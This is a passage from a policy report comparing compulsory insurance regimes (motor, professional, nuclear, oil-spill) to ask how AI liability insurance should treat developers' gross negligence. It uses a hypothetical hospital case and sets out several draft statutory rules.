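Recourse can leave an injured person without compensation if that person must also repay the insurer. In a 2009 High Court judgment published by The National Archives, a young man had been hurt in a car he had allowed someone else to drive. His insurer said it might in theory have to pay him, but he would then have to repay the full amount. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that an injured person's claim could not automatically fail in these circumstances, and English courts then limited the insurer's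 recovery to a proportionate amount. A hospital harmed by an AI system it had deployed carelessly could face the same problem, so a recourse rule for AI should cover victims who share the blame.

### European rules on motor insurance

The EU's Motor Insurance Directive requires cover of at least €6.45 million per accident for injuries, or €1.3 million per injured person, and €1.3 million for property damage. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. The directive no longer binds Britain, but much of the British law described above was written to comply with it or its predecessors.

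The leading case is *Ruiz Bernáldez* (1996), which concerned drunk driving, a clear example of recklessness. A drunk driver in Spain had damaged someone's property, and Spanish law allowed his insurer not to pay. The European Court of Justice held that a compulsory motor policy must compensate the victim even if the driver was drunk, because the insurance exists to protect victims. The insurer could still have a right to recover the money from the driver.

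The court has since applied this reasoning to other defences. In *Candolin* (2005), it held that national law could not refuse or disproportionately limit a passenger's compensation merely because he had got into a car with a drunk driver. In *Fidelidade* (2017), it held that an insurer could not avoid paying victims because the policyholder had lied about who usually drove the car. The main exception is for passengers who got into a vehicle they knew was stolen.

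Under section 117 of Germany's Insurance Contract Act, a compulsory liability insurer generally still owes the victim even when it no longer owes its policyholder anything. The victim can therefore generally still claim from the insurer in cases where the driver may lose cover for driving drunk or without a licence. Minimum cover for German drivers is €7.5 million for injuries and €1.3 million for property damage.

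However, section 117 requires the insurer to pay only within "the risk it has assumed", so a lawful exclusion, such as the one for a lawyer's knowing breach of duty, can still defeat a victim's claim. Section 114 allows exclusions in a compulsory policy only if they don't endanger the purpose of the insurance. A court would have to decide whether a gross negligence exclusion would endanger that purpose, unless the legislature had already decided this.

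For most breaches of the policy before an accident, including drunk driving, a German motor insurer can reclaim no more than €5,000 from the policyholder. The cap doesn't protect someone who obtained the car through a crime. A drunk driver who causes €2 million of harm may pay only 0.25% of it, and the law relies on fines, prison and the loss of a driving licence for most of the deterrence.

### Who gets paid first after recourse?

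In motor insurance, the policy usually covers the victim's whole loss, so the insurer's recourse against the driver doesn't affect what the victim receives. Losses from an AI accident could easily exceed the policy limit, and the insurer's recourse against the developer could then reduce what victims receive. In the hospital case, the developer's $60 million is exactly enough to pay what its $200 million policy leaves unpaid.

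Now suppose the insurer can reclaim its $200 million because the developer was reckless, while the patients are still claiming their remaining $60 million from the developer. If the developer becomes insolvent with $60 million in assets and the two claims rank equally, the patients receive about $14 million and the insurer about $46 million. The patients end up with about $214 million of the $260 million they were owed, although the insurance payout and the developer's assets together would have paid them in full.

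German law avoids this result in compulsory schemes where the victim has no direct claim against the insurer. An insurer that pays a victim despite owing its policyholder nothing takes over the victim's claim against the policyholder, but cannot use it to the victim's disadvantage. In the hospital case, the patients would collect their $60 million first and the insurer would recover nothing. That order seems right because the insurer, unlike the patients, was paid to take the risk.

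### Deliberate harm and guarantee funds

Motor schemes are also meant to compensate people whom a driver hurts on purpose. In Germany, a liability insurer does not have to pay the victim of deliberate harm, but a guarantee fund financed by motor insurers generally compensates the victim. The fund also covers accidents caused by uninsured or unidentified drivers, though it pays only if the victim can't get the money elsewhere.

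In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau has done similar work since 1946. All motor insurers must belong to it and pass its costs on through premiums. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), a driver had deliberately dragged a security officer with his van. The Court of Appeal held that the bureau had to pay the officer, because the rule against profiting from one's own crime applies to the driver, not his victim.

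Property is less well protected. In *Bristol Alliance v Williams* (2012), a driver deliberately crashed into a building, and his policy excluded deliberate acts. The Court of Appeal held that section 151 did not make his insurer pay for the damage, because the policy had never covered it. The building's owner had its own insurance, so the dispute was over which insurer would bear the loss. But the judgment shows that even a motor insurer can rely on a well-drafted exclusion to refuse payment where it could not rely on a policyholder's breach of a condition.

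A compensation fund is useful because no insurance law can guarantee cover in every case. It would pay victims of an AI developer that had ignored the mandate or whose insurer had a valid exclusion. It also makes careful companies pay for harm caused by reckless ones, and each company's share is larger when there are few of them.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Minimum limit | Can gross negligence defeat the victim's claim on the insurance? | Permitted refusal for worse conduct | Can the victim claim from the insurer? | Can the insurer recover from the wrongdoer? |
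| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solicitors, England and Wales | £2 million or £3 million per claim | No | Dishonesty, only against those involved | Mainly if the firm is insolvent | Yes, for dishonesty or misleading the insurer, but not for gross negligence alone |
| Lawyers, Germany | €250,000 per claim; more for many firms | No | Knowing breach of duty, except for some firms | Only if the lawyer is insolvent or missing | Yes, if it had to pay despite owing the lawyer nothing |
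| Doctors, Wisconsin | $1 million per incident, $3 million per year | Probably not | State fund does not pay for intentional crimes | Yes | No general right for gross negligence |
| Doctors, United Kingdom | None, but must be appropriate | Possibly, since terms vary | Depends on the arrangement | Depends on the arrangement | Depends on the arrangement |
| Employers, Great Britain | £5 million per incident | No, if the clause turns on lack of care | Unclear for deliberate harm | Mainly if the employer is insolvent | Yes, if the policy provides for it |
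| Drivers, Great Britain | Unlimited for injury; £1.2 million for property | No | Deliberate harm, but a fund usually pays for injuries | Yes, in most cases | Yes, if it paid only because the Act required it |
| Drivers, Germany | €7.5 million for injury; €1.3 million for property | No | Deliberate harm, but a fund usually pays | Yes | Yes, usually up to €5,000 |

The schemes that spell out their terms all protect victims against gross negligence, but they differ on what should happen after victims are paid. An AI insurance law that let insurers leave victims unpaid for gross negligence would be unusual. The British rules for doctors are the least protective because they require cover without specifying what it must include. A law that only required AI developers to hold "adequate" insurance would have the same problem.

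### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Germany has about 167,000 lawyers, according to their national federation, BRAK (2026). If they split one claim for the minimum €250,000 equally, each would pay about €1.50. Ten AI developers splitting one $200 million claim would each pay $20 million. A lawyers' insurer can therefore absorb the cost of a few reckless policyholders, but a single reckless developer could ruin an insurer that specialised in frontier AI.

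Insurers of doctors and drivers also have decades of claims data, so they can estimate how often gross negligence will occur and include the expected cost in the premium. Wisconsin requires malpractice insurers to report every paid claim each month, with the cause and severity of the injury. An AI insurer would have to guess how often gross negligence will occur, and would probably charge extra for the uncertainty or refuse to sell the cover.

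Most of the limits are also small. The main exception is unlimited injury cover for British drivers, but the cost of a road accident is limited by how many people one vehicle can harm. Even the Selby crash cost only about a tenth of the $200 million policy in the hospital case. A faulty AI model, by contrast, could injure people in thousands of places at once.

These schemes can cover reckless conduct generously because the law punishes it in other ways. A regulator can stop a solicitor or doctor from practising, and a court can send a dangerous driver to prison. Frontier AI developers generally don't need a licence, so fewer penalties would remain if a law guaranteed their cover for recklessness. This is a good reason to give AI insurers a right of recourse against reckless developers for much more than the €5,000 that German insurers can usually recover from a drunk driver.

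## How do the nuclear and oil-spill regimes treat reckless operators?

Nuclear plants and oil tankers are more like frontier AI than cars are, in that accidents are rare but a single one can cost billions of dollars. The main laws on both require operators to show in advance that they can pay, and none lets an insurer refuse to pay merely because the operator was grossly negligent. The laws differ on what the operator itself should pay. American oil-spill law removes the cap on an operator's liability if it was grossly negligent, while American nuclear law keeps the cap however badly the operator behaved.

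### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the prevailing view was that companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. It has renewed the Act several times, most recently through 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying this regime for frontier AI.

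For one accident at a large commercial reactor, the Act caps liability at about $16.3 billion.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | Operators of all 95 covered reactors, $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same operators, another 5% | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

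The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* requires operators of large reactors to carry as much private insurance as the market offers on reasonable terms. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium in 2025 at about $1.5 million per site. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* page describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit, so each payment reduces the coverage left for later accidents unless the insurers agree to restore it.

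If damages exceed $500 million, every operator of a large reactor has to contribute, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* limits these contributions, called retrospective premiums, to $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24.714 million due in one year. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask Congress to advance the money.

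Each operator must prove every year that it could pay its share, for example with a letter of credit or evidence of sufficient cash flow. If it fails to pay, the commission can pay on its behalf, take a lien on its property and eventually suspend its licence. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.58 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant, which gives it a strong reason to care how competitors run their reactors. But a careful operator pays as much per reactor as the one that caused the accident.

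Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, total payments above 15% of the cap need its approval. The court then approves a plan for dividing the rest among victims, rather than leaving it to whoever claims first. The plan must set money aside for injuries that may appear years later, such as cancers.

For damages beyond the cap, the President must send Congress one or more plans for full compensation within 90 days of the court's finding. The Act commits Congress to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary", which may include a new charge on the nuclear industry. This commitment does not guarantee payment, because one Congress cannot force a later one to spend money and the Act does not identify a source of funds. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion in damages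 to the public. It calculates that the cap for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

No American accident has come close to testing this. For Three Mile Island, the most expensive so far, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of the $140 million then available. They paid quickly. Their staff gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

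The Act requires much less from operators of small reactors. The operator of a reactor with a capacity below 100 megawatts needs between $4.5 million and $74 million of cover and owes no retrospective premiums. The federal government pays any further damages, up to a total of $560 million. Critics say the Act as a whole subsidises nuclear power by sparing operators the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that it pays victims more reliably, and probably faster, than ordinary lawsuits would.

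### Why an operator's fault matters so little

A nuclear operator's insurer has almost no opportunity to argue about gross negligence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) includes a model policy that the commission accepts as proof of cover. Under this policy, the insurer must pay "all sums" that the operator legally owes for injury and property damage caused by the nuclear hazard. The policy excludes such things as war, nuclear weapons work, workers' compensation and damage to the plant itself, but no exclusion removes liability cover because the operator was negligent or reckless.

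After a serious accident, the victims do not have to prove fault either. The operator and its insurers agree in advance to waive any defence based on the operator's lack of fault or the victim's own carelessness. They also waive the defence that an unforeseeable event, such as a third person's conduct, caused the accident. An AI developer that had signed such a waiver could not blame the hospital for connecting the model to its alarms.

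The waivers apply only to what the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The commission must find that a substantial amount of radiation escaped and that people outside the plant suffered serious harm, such as five people killed or hospitalized within 30 days, or $5 million of damage. It decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify. After a smaller accident, victims may have to prove negligence under state law, but the policy has no gross negligence exclusion in those cases either.

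The insurers have a remedy for dangerous conduct, but they must use it before an accident. The model policy lets them inspect the plant and its records at any time. If an inspector finds an unduly dangerous condition and the operator does not correct it when asked, the insurers can suspend the operator's cover by notifying the operator and the federal regulator. The suspension takes effect at midnight at the end of the regulator's next business day. The regulator can then suspend or revoke the licence of an operator without adequate cover.

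This is a better safeguard than an exclusion that the insurer invokes after people have been hurt. In the hospital case, an AI insurer with the same power could have told the developer to fix the model after the three bad runs. The nuclear clause works because a regulator can shut the plant. But once the model was running in thousands of hospitals, suspending cover would do little good, because the danger would continue and the next victims would have no insurer to pay them.

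The nuclear liability cap has no exception for gross negligence or recklessness, so an operator that ignored repeated warnings would owe victims no more than a careful one. It could still face fines, prosecution and the loss of its licence, and the accident would probably ruin its reactor. These consequences deter recklessness in place of unlimited liability.

Punitive damages are a partial exception. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not rule out a $10 million punitive award over an employee's contamination with plutonium. In 1988 Congress barred punitive damages against anyone for whom the federal government must pay under an indemnity agreement. The bar protects taxpayers from paying for a company's punishment. It is less clear whether it applies to large commercial reactors, because private insurers and other operators provide the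 money for those claims.

### Contractors that the government indemnifies

The most generous treatment of reckless conduct applies to companies that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy, including weapons sites. The department must indemnify them for accidents, currently up to $16.6 billion, which is also the limit of their liability. It may require them to carry some insurance of their own, but it doesn't have to. The indemnity has no exception for gross negligence or even wilful misconduct, so the government would still have to pay the victims if a contractor knowingly disregarded a safety warning.

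Critics object that the contractor earns a fee for managing the danger while taxpayers pay for its recklessness. Defenders usually reply that an exception for recklessness would delay payment to victims while lawyers argued about fault, and that few companies would accept the work if one employee's misconduct could bankrupt them. The department can also fine contractors for breaking safety rules, though a nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fee under the contract. Contractors' employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations.

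The defence is a convincing reason to pay the victims but not to let the contractor keep its profit. In 2001 the House of Representatives passed a bill, H.R. 2983, under which the government would still have paid victims, but the Attorney General could have recovered money from a contractor whose managers had committed intentional misconduct, up to its profit on the contract. The bill did not become law, and the present statute contains no such right. A similar rule for gross negligence would answer the critics better, because managers rarely intend an accident.

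### Tankers and the 1992 Civil Liability Convention

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention governs oil spills from tankers in most coastal countries, though not in the United States. It makes the shipowner strictly liable for pollution damage, with a few exceptions such as war and sabotage. In return, it caps the owner's liability based on the ship's size, from about $6 million for a small tanker to roughly $125 million for the largest.

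A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have a government certificate showing that the owner is insured up to the liability cap. Member states must not let their own ships trade without one, and must require cover from foreign tankers that use their ports. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner is bankrupt, lied to obtain the policy or missed a premium. The insurer can use the owner's defences under the convention. It can also refuse to pay if the damage resulted from the owner's own wilful misconduct, but it cannot refuse for gross negligence.

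The owner loses its liability cap under a separate test, much like the one in *Peracomo*, the Canadian case about the fisherman. The victims must prove that the owner itself intended the damage or acted recklessly, knowing that damage would probably result. The crew's conduct does not count as the owner's. An owner that sends out a badly maintained tanker, hoping it will survive one more voyage, may be grossly negligent but will probably keep the cap. Even if the owner loses the cap, the insurer's liability remains capped.

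The drafters evidently expected cases in which the owner would face unlimited liability and the insurer would still pay up to its limit. Such cases may be rare, because an owner can lose its insurance for misconduct too mild to lose it the cap on its liability, as the fisherman did. The 2021 International Maritime Organization resolution aligns the test for losing the cap with the test for losing insurance, so an owner would become liable for more money at about the same time as it lost the insurance to pay for it.

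Oil-spill victims can also claim from the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which are financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea and pay when the owner and its insurer cannot or need not pay enough. Including what the owner's side pays, total compensation can reach about $280 million per spill under the main fund, or about $1 billion in countries that have joined a supplementary fund. If an insurer proved wilful misconduct, the oil industry would therefore still compensate most victims through these funds.

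After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the owner's insurer deposited about €23 million, the convention cap, with a Spanish court. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted the captain of a reckless environmental crime, denied the owner the cap and held the insurer liable up to the policy's full $1 billion limit. The insurer resisted in the English courts, relying partly on a clause under which it owed nothing until the owner had paid the victims. An insurer can predict its liability under a compulsory layer only if courts agree on where that layer ends.

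### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska. The Act makes the operator of a ship or offshore well strictly liable and, like the convention, caps that liability. But an operator can lose the American cap much more easily. It loses the cap if the spill results from gross negligence or from a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating rule, whether by the operator itself or by its employees or contractors. An American operator could therefore lose its cap because of a grossly negligent captain like the Solong's, even if its management was not at fault.

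The amount of insurance required does not rise when the cap is removed. The U.S. Code's *Subrogation* and financial responsibility provisions require a ship to have cover for the most it could owe with the cap in place. The Act calls whoever provides this cover a "guarantor", because insurance is only one way of providing it. Customs officials must withhold clearance from a ship without cover, and the government can detain or seize it.

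Victims of a spill from a ship can claim directly from the guarantor. The U.S. Code's *Financial responsibility* section lists the only defences it has left:

- any defence that the operator has under the Act, such as an act of war or an exceptional natural disaster;
- any defence that the regulator has authorised in its rules on acceptable cover;
- wilful misconduct by the operator.

The guarantor "may not invoke any other defense" that it could have used against the operator. It therefore cannot reject a victim's claim because the operator was grossly negligent, lied on its application or stopped paying premiums. A regulator could in theory use its power to authorise defences to add gross negligence to the list, but the Coast Guard's rules for ships have not done so. The U.S. Code also caps the guarantor's total liability for a spill at the amount it agreed to provide.

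Suppose a ship's liability cap is $100 million, its guarantor has provided that amount, and a spill causes $300 million of damage. The guarantor pays $100 million whether the crew was negligent or grossly negligent. The operator owes the other $200 million if the crew was grossly negligent, but none of it if the crew was merely negligent and broke no safety rule. The guarantor can therefore price its risk without predicting how a court will classify the crew's conduct, unless that conduct might amount to wilful misconduct.

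The U.S. Code's *Financial responsibility* section on hazardous substances released from ships also combines direct action with a wilful misconduct defence.

The rules for offshore oil wells are weaker. Operators must generally show that they can pay $35 million, or $10 million closer to shore, and the government can raise this to at most $150 million. Private victims can claim directly from the guarantor only if the operator is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy, but the federal government can do so at any time.

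The shipowners' mutual clubs, which insure most of the world's large ships, refused to provide the required guarantees because they objected to facing direct claims without their usual defences. Shipowners warned that tankers would stop serving American ports when the requirement took effect in 1994. Specialist companies offered the guarantees instead, and trade continued. A guarantee requirement can therefore work even when the main insurers refuse to take part, although guaranteeing a ship up to a known cap is easier than insuring an AI model with no comparable record.

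### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

As in the hospital example, a failed safety test played a large part in the case. Hours before the explosion, workers lowered the pressure in the well to check the seal. The readings showed the well was probably leaking, but the people in charge accepted a harmless explanation and declared the test a success. A BP engineer on shore learned of the odd reading by telephone and did not stop the work.

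In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the fault. He found Transocean (30%) and Halliburton (3%) only negligent. Misreading a test might have been ordinary negligence on its own, but Barbier also relied on a series of earlier decisions in which BP had accepted more danger to save time or money. An AI developer that dismissed three bad runs could face the same argument if it had also shortened its testing and overruled its safety staff.

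The 2014 finding had less effect than it could have had on what BP owed under the Oil Pollution Act, because BP had announced in 2010 that it would not rely on the Act's liability cap. The Act then capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, in addition to clean-up costs. It may still have influenced BP's decision, since BP would have lost the cap if a court had found either gross negligence or a relevant breach of safety rules.

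The finding of gross negligence mattered more for penalties under another law, the Clean Water Act. The maximum was $1,100 per barrel for an ordinary spill and $4,300 for one caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Barbier later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels for calculating the penalty. The finding therefore raised BP's maximum penalty from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP settled for a penalty of $5.5 billion, about $2 billion more than the maximum without that finding. The penalty was part of a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and the Gulf states, which a court approved in 2016.

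BP paid most of the cost itself. By 2018 it had recorded charges of about $65 billion for the disaster, and it sold many of its businesses to raise money. Its partners in the well, Anadarko and MOEX, contributed about $5 billion. BP had little outside insurance because it mainly insured itself through a captive, an insurer it owned. It tried to claim under Transocean's $750 million of liability cover, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that those policies did not cover BP for oil from below the surface.

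The law could have required BP to guarantee at most $150 million, or about 0.2% of the eventual cost. Victims were paid because BP was one of the world's richest companies. A small operator would have gone bankrupt and left most of the bill to the federal oil-spill fund, which has its own limit, and to the people and businesses of the Gulf coast.

BP had agreed to cover its contractor Transocean's liability for pollution from the well. In 2012 Judge Barbier ruled that BP had to cover compensatory damages even if Transocean had been grossly negligent, but not punitive damages or Clean Water Act penalties. New York's highest court made much the same distinction in the *Austro* case.

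The 2014 ruling that increased BP's penalties could also have given an outside guarantor an argument for not paying the victims. Barbier called BP's conduct reckless, and some courts treat recklessness as wilful misconduct, which is one of the guarantor's remaining defences.

### What recklessness would do to the hospital patients

In the hospital case, the patients' compensation would depend heavily on which of these designs the law followed. Suppose a law capped the developer's liability at $200 million and required it to insure that full amount from the first dollar. As before, the patients' losses are $260 million and the developer has $60 million of its own. The table shows what the patients would receive under rules copied from each regime, before any help from a compensation fund or Congress.

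| Rules copied from | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence | Wilful misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oil Pollution Act | $200 million | $260 million | $60 million |
| Civil Liability Convention | $200 million | $200 million | $60 million |
| Price-Anderson Act | $260 million | $260 million | $260 million, unless other law bars the insurance |

The first row applies if the developer broke no safety rule and the insurer's wilful misconduct defence succeeds. In the last row, other developers pay the $60 million that the policy does not cover, and the cap is high enough to include it.

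Only the Oil Pollution Act clearly makes gross negligence more expensive for the operator while leaving the insurance in place. Under the same rule, the developer would lose nothing directly for ordinary negligence, because the insurer would pay everything up to the cap, but it would lose its entire $60 million for gross negligence. The patients would also have a reason to prove gross negligence, whereas under an exclusion, proving it would lose them the insurance money.

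Under both oil regimes, claimants would have to avoid proving wilful misconduct, because that finding could cost them $200 million of insurance. A court might also stretch the term to cover recklessness. A legislature that copied the Oil Pollution Act for AI should therefore define wilful misconduct as deliberate harm, or provide a fund to pay the insured amount when the insurer's defence succeeds.

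## Could a regulator stop insurers from excluding gross negligence in AI policies?

A regulator could stop insurers from excluding gross negligence if a legislature gave it that power. A legislature that makes AI insurance compulsory can also decide what the policies must cover, including harm caused by gross negligence. A regulator has only the powers that a statute grants it, so it could not ban the exclusion just because it thought the exclusion was bad for victims.

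A ban on the exclusion would be harder to enforce than to make. An insurer can often limit its cover in the same way with a different clause, and a developer can often buy from an insurer that the state barely regulates. Insurers can also choose not to sell AI cover.

### State and federal power in the United States

American states regulate most insurance because Congress chose to leave it to them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1868 that issuing an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, but in 1944 it applied federal antitrust law to an association of insurers. The 1944 ruling raised doubts about whether states could still regulate and tax insurance (Congressional Research Service, 2007). Congress responded in 1945 with a statute, now codified as the *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2023), that leaves the business of insurance to state law. A federal statute does not override a state insurance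 law unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance".

Congress could therefore ban the exclusion nationwide, but the law should mention insurance expressly. If it only told developers to carry "adequate financial protection", an insurer in a state that allows gross negligence exclusions could argue that state law still governed its policy. The federal law would not have to be mainly about insurance, though. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a federal banking law letting national banks sell insurance in small towns overrode a Florida law against it.

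McCarran-Ferguson could also protect a state's ban on the exclusion. The White House has asked Congress to displace state AI laws. If Congress did so without mentioning insurance, a state could argue that its rules on policy terms survived. The state would have more trouble defending the duty to buy the policy, which regulates AI companies rather than insurers, and the ban would protect few people without that duty.

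State insurance departments already review the standard wording, or "forms", of many policies. Depending on the state and the type of insurance, a licensed insurer must either wait for approval or file the form before using it. The department can typically reject a form that is illegal, misleading or unfair. It might try to reject a gross negligence exclusion as unfair, but the insurer would probably challenge that decision in court. A statute that named the exclusion as grounds for rejection would avoid that dispute. A federal agency would also need clear authority, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts must decide what a statute allows without deferring to the agency's reading.

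State regulators' review of policy forms has done little to keep AI cover in ordinary business policies. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Those policies were voluntary, and probably no statute required regulators to refuse. The regulators' own work on AI is mostly about how insurers use it. Mondaq describes a set of examination questions on this subject, which regulators hope to adopt in November 2026.

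Some states also exempt large commercial policyholders from form filing. The *Rate and Form Options Manual* (2004), an industry guide, explains the exemption by saying that such buyers supposedly know a lot about insurance. A compulsory AI policy should not qualify for it, because the developer's knowledge of insurance does not protect the patients.

### What courts do with a forbidden clause

If an insurer sells a policy with a forbidden exclusion, a court will usually enforce the policy as if the insurer had followed the law, since cancelling it would leave the victim with nothing. New York has a general statute to this effect, and California has one for certain liability policies. In *Wildman v. Government Employees' Insurance Co.* (1957), a California car policy covered only the owner and his immediate family, although state law required cover for anyone driving with the owner's permission.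 The California Supreme Court treated the policy as if it included the required cover.

Many American courts disregard an unlawful exclusion only up to the compulsory minimum. Suppose the law required $200 million of cover and a developer bought $500 million under a policy that excluded gross negligence. A court might make the insurer pay the first $200 million but let it rely on the exclusion for the other $300 million. That is a reasonable compromise, since the law didn't require the developer to buy more than $200 million. But a legislature that wants to ban the exclusion across the whole policy should say so in the statute.

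### The European Union

Each EU member state can decide which insurance to make compulsory and what it must cover. Under Article 179 of Solvency II, the main EU directive on insurers, a policy satisfies a national insurance duty only if it complies with that country's specific rules for it (*Related obligations*, in the rulebook of EIOPA, the EU insurance supervisor). If France required AI developers to carry insurance without a gross negligence exclusion, a policy with that exclusion would not meet the requirement.

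However, a member state can't run an American-style system of prior approval, because the directive's *Specific Provisions for Insurance and Reinsurance* forbid governments to require approval of policy wording before insurers use it. For compulsory insurance, a government may still require insurers to send it the wording in advance, and may require the insurance certificate to include a declaration that the policy meets the national rules. So a country would have to ban the exclusion in legislation, watch for violations and rely on courts to strike down the offending clauses.

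An insurer authorised in one member state can generally sell throughout the EU. Article 180 of the directive lets other countries object only if the contract conflicts with rules protecting "the general good". A ban designed to protect accident victims would probably qualify if it applied equally to domestic and foreign insurers. An insurer also couldn't easily avoid the ban by choosing another country's law for the contract. Under the EU's Rome I regulation, the law of the country that made the insurance compulsory prevails if it conflicts with the law of the country where the risk is located.

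### Five ways to write the rule

The simplest rule bans the exclusion outright:

> An insurer must not exclude or reduce cover under a compulsory AI policy because the policyholder, or anyone acting for it, was negligent, grossly negligent or reckless. Any term with that effect is void.

Without the words "or reduce", an insurer could cover gross negligence but pay at most $1 million for it, or raise the developer's retention from $10 million to $199 million. But the clause, like the British rules for employers, still lets the insurer exclude whole kinds of harm, such as any harm done by models that operate other software.

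The second option is to list the permitted exclusions and forbid all others, as the regulator of English solicitors does:

> A compulsory AI policy must cover all compensatory damages that the policyholder owes for harm from its models. The insurer may exclude only harm that the policyholder intended, war, damage to the policyholder's own property, fines, and punitive damages.

A closed list of permitted exclusions prevents the insurer from excluding models that operate other software, but the drafters have to anticipate every exclusion that insurers reasonably need. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. If Lloyd's required the same exclusion for AI and the list did not permit it, those insurers could not sell compliant policies. The legislature could let a regulator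 add to the list, but insurers would then lobby the regulator for more exclusions. The list should also define intent, because insurers would try to interpret the permitted exclusions broadly, for instance by arguing that a developer "intended" any harm it had been warned about.

A third rule lets the exclusion bind the policyholder but not the victim, much as motor insurance does with drunk driving:

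An insurer and its policyholder may agree to exclude gross negligence, but the insurer must still pay injured people as if the exclusion did not exist. The insurer may recover that payment from the policyholder only after injured people have collected everything the policyholder owes them.

The insurer might ask the developer for collateral, such as a bank guarantee, which would be acceptable as long as the money remained available for victims too. The insurer also has a conflict of interest, because it is supposed to defend the developer in court but could reclaim its payout from the developer if the court found gross negligence. The law could require the insurer to fund independent lawyers for the developer's defense, and to prove gross negligence in a separate case after it has paid the victims. California already requires insurers to pay for independent lawyers in some conflicts of this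 kind.

Under the fourth option, the exclusion applies only if senior managers were at fault:

> An insurer may exclude gross negligence only if a director, or an executive with the power to stop the model's release, was personally grossly negligent in causing the harm.

The patients would still have the insurance if the release team ignored the three bad runs without telling anyone, but not if the executive read the report and shipped the model anyway. This distinction is fairer to the developer's shareholders than to the patients, who have no more control over an executive than over an engineer. A developer could also keep its cover by giving the release decision to a committee of middle managers, so that no executive was personally involved. A court might decide that setting up such a committee was itself grossly negligent, but nobody could rely on that.

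The last option accepts the exclusion and has a fund pay instead:

> If an insurer refuses a claim because of gross negligence, the AI Compensation Fund must pay the injured person what the insurer would have paid. The fund takes over the claim against the insurer and the policyholder. Developers must finance the fund in proportion to their revenue.

Insurers would then have a reason to allege gross negligence after every serious accident, because the fund would pay if they succeeded. The fund needs the right to challenge an insurer's refusal to pay. It also needs to pay claims during the dispute, which could last years. The table shows who would bear the $200 million of insured loss in the hospital case under each rule, assuming that the release team's gross negligence counts as the developer's.

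| Rule | Only the release team was grossly negligent | Executives were grossly negligent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban the exclusion | Insurer | Insurer |
| Closed list of exclusions | Insurer | Insurer |
| Pay the victim, then recourse | Insurer, because the developer has nothing left to recover | Insurer, for the same reason |
| Exclusion for senior management only | Insurer | Patients |
| Exclusion with a fund | Fund, and so other developers | Fund, and so other developers |

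### Surplus-lines and foreign insurers

A developer might avoid these rules by buying from an unlicensed insurer. American states let these insurers, called surplus-lines insurers, sell cover that licensed insurers don't offer, or don't offer in large enough amounts. According to a guide by the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, states generally don't regulate surplus-lines insurers' prices or policy forms. If a surplus-lines insurer fails, its policyholders can't claim from the state guaranty funds that protect customers of licensed insurers. The law firm Locke Lord says the states concentrate on regulating the brokers who arrange these policies.

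A frontier developer could easily reach this market. A broker normally has to check whether licensed insurers will cover a risk before placing it with a surplus-lines insurer. The U.S. Code's *State-Based Insurance Reform* (2019) lifts that requirement for large buyers that ask in writing for a surplus-lines policy. A company qualifies if it has a professional risk manager, paid more than $100,000 in commercial premiums over the past year, and meets one of several size tests, such as annual revenue above $50 million (adjusted for inflation).

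The same statute gives control over the sale of surplus-lines insurance to the policyholder's home state, usually the state where it has its principal place of business. Suppose Illinois banned the exclusion and a San Francisco developer bought a surplus-lines policy that contained it. If Illinois tried to enforce the ban against that policy, the insurer could argue that only California's rules applied, even though the injured patients were in Illinois.

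Foreign insurers can also sell through this market, and a state cannot stop a broker from using one on the NAIC's approved list. A developer might also buy directly from an insurer abroad, and Locke Lord notes that most states treat direct purchases as outside their surplus-lines rules. Victims might then have to enforce an American judgment overseas.

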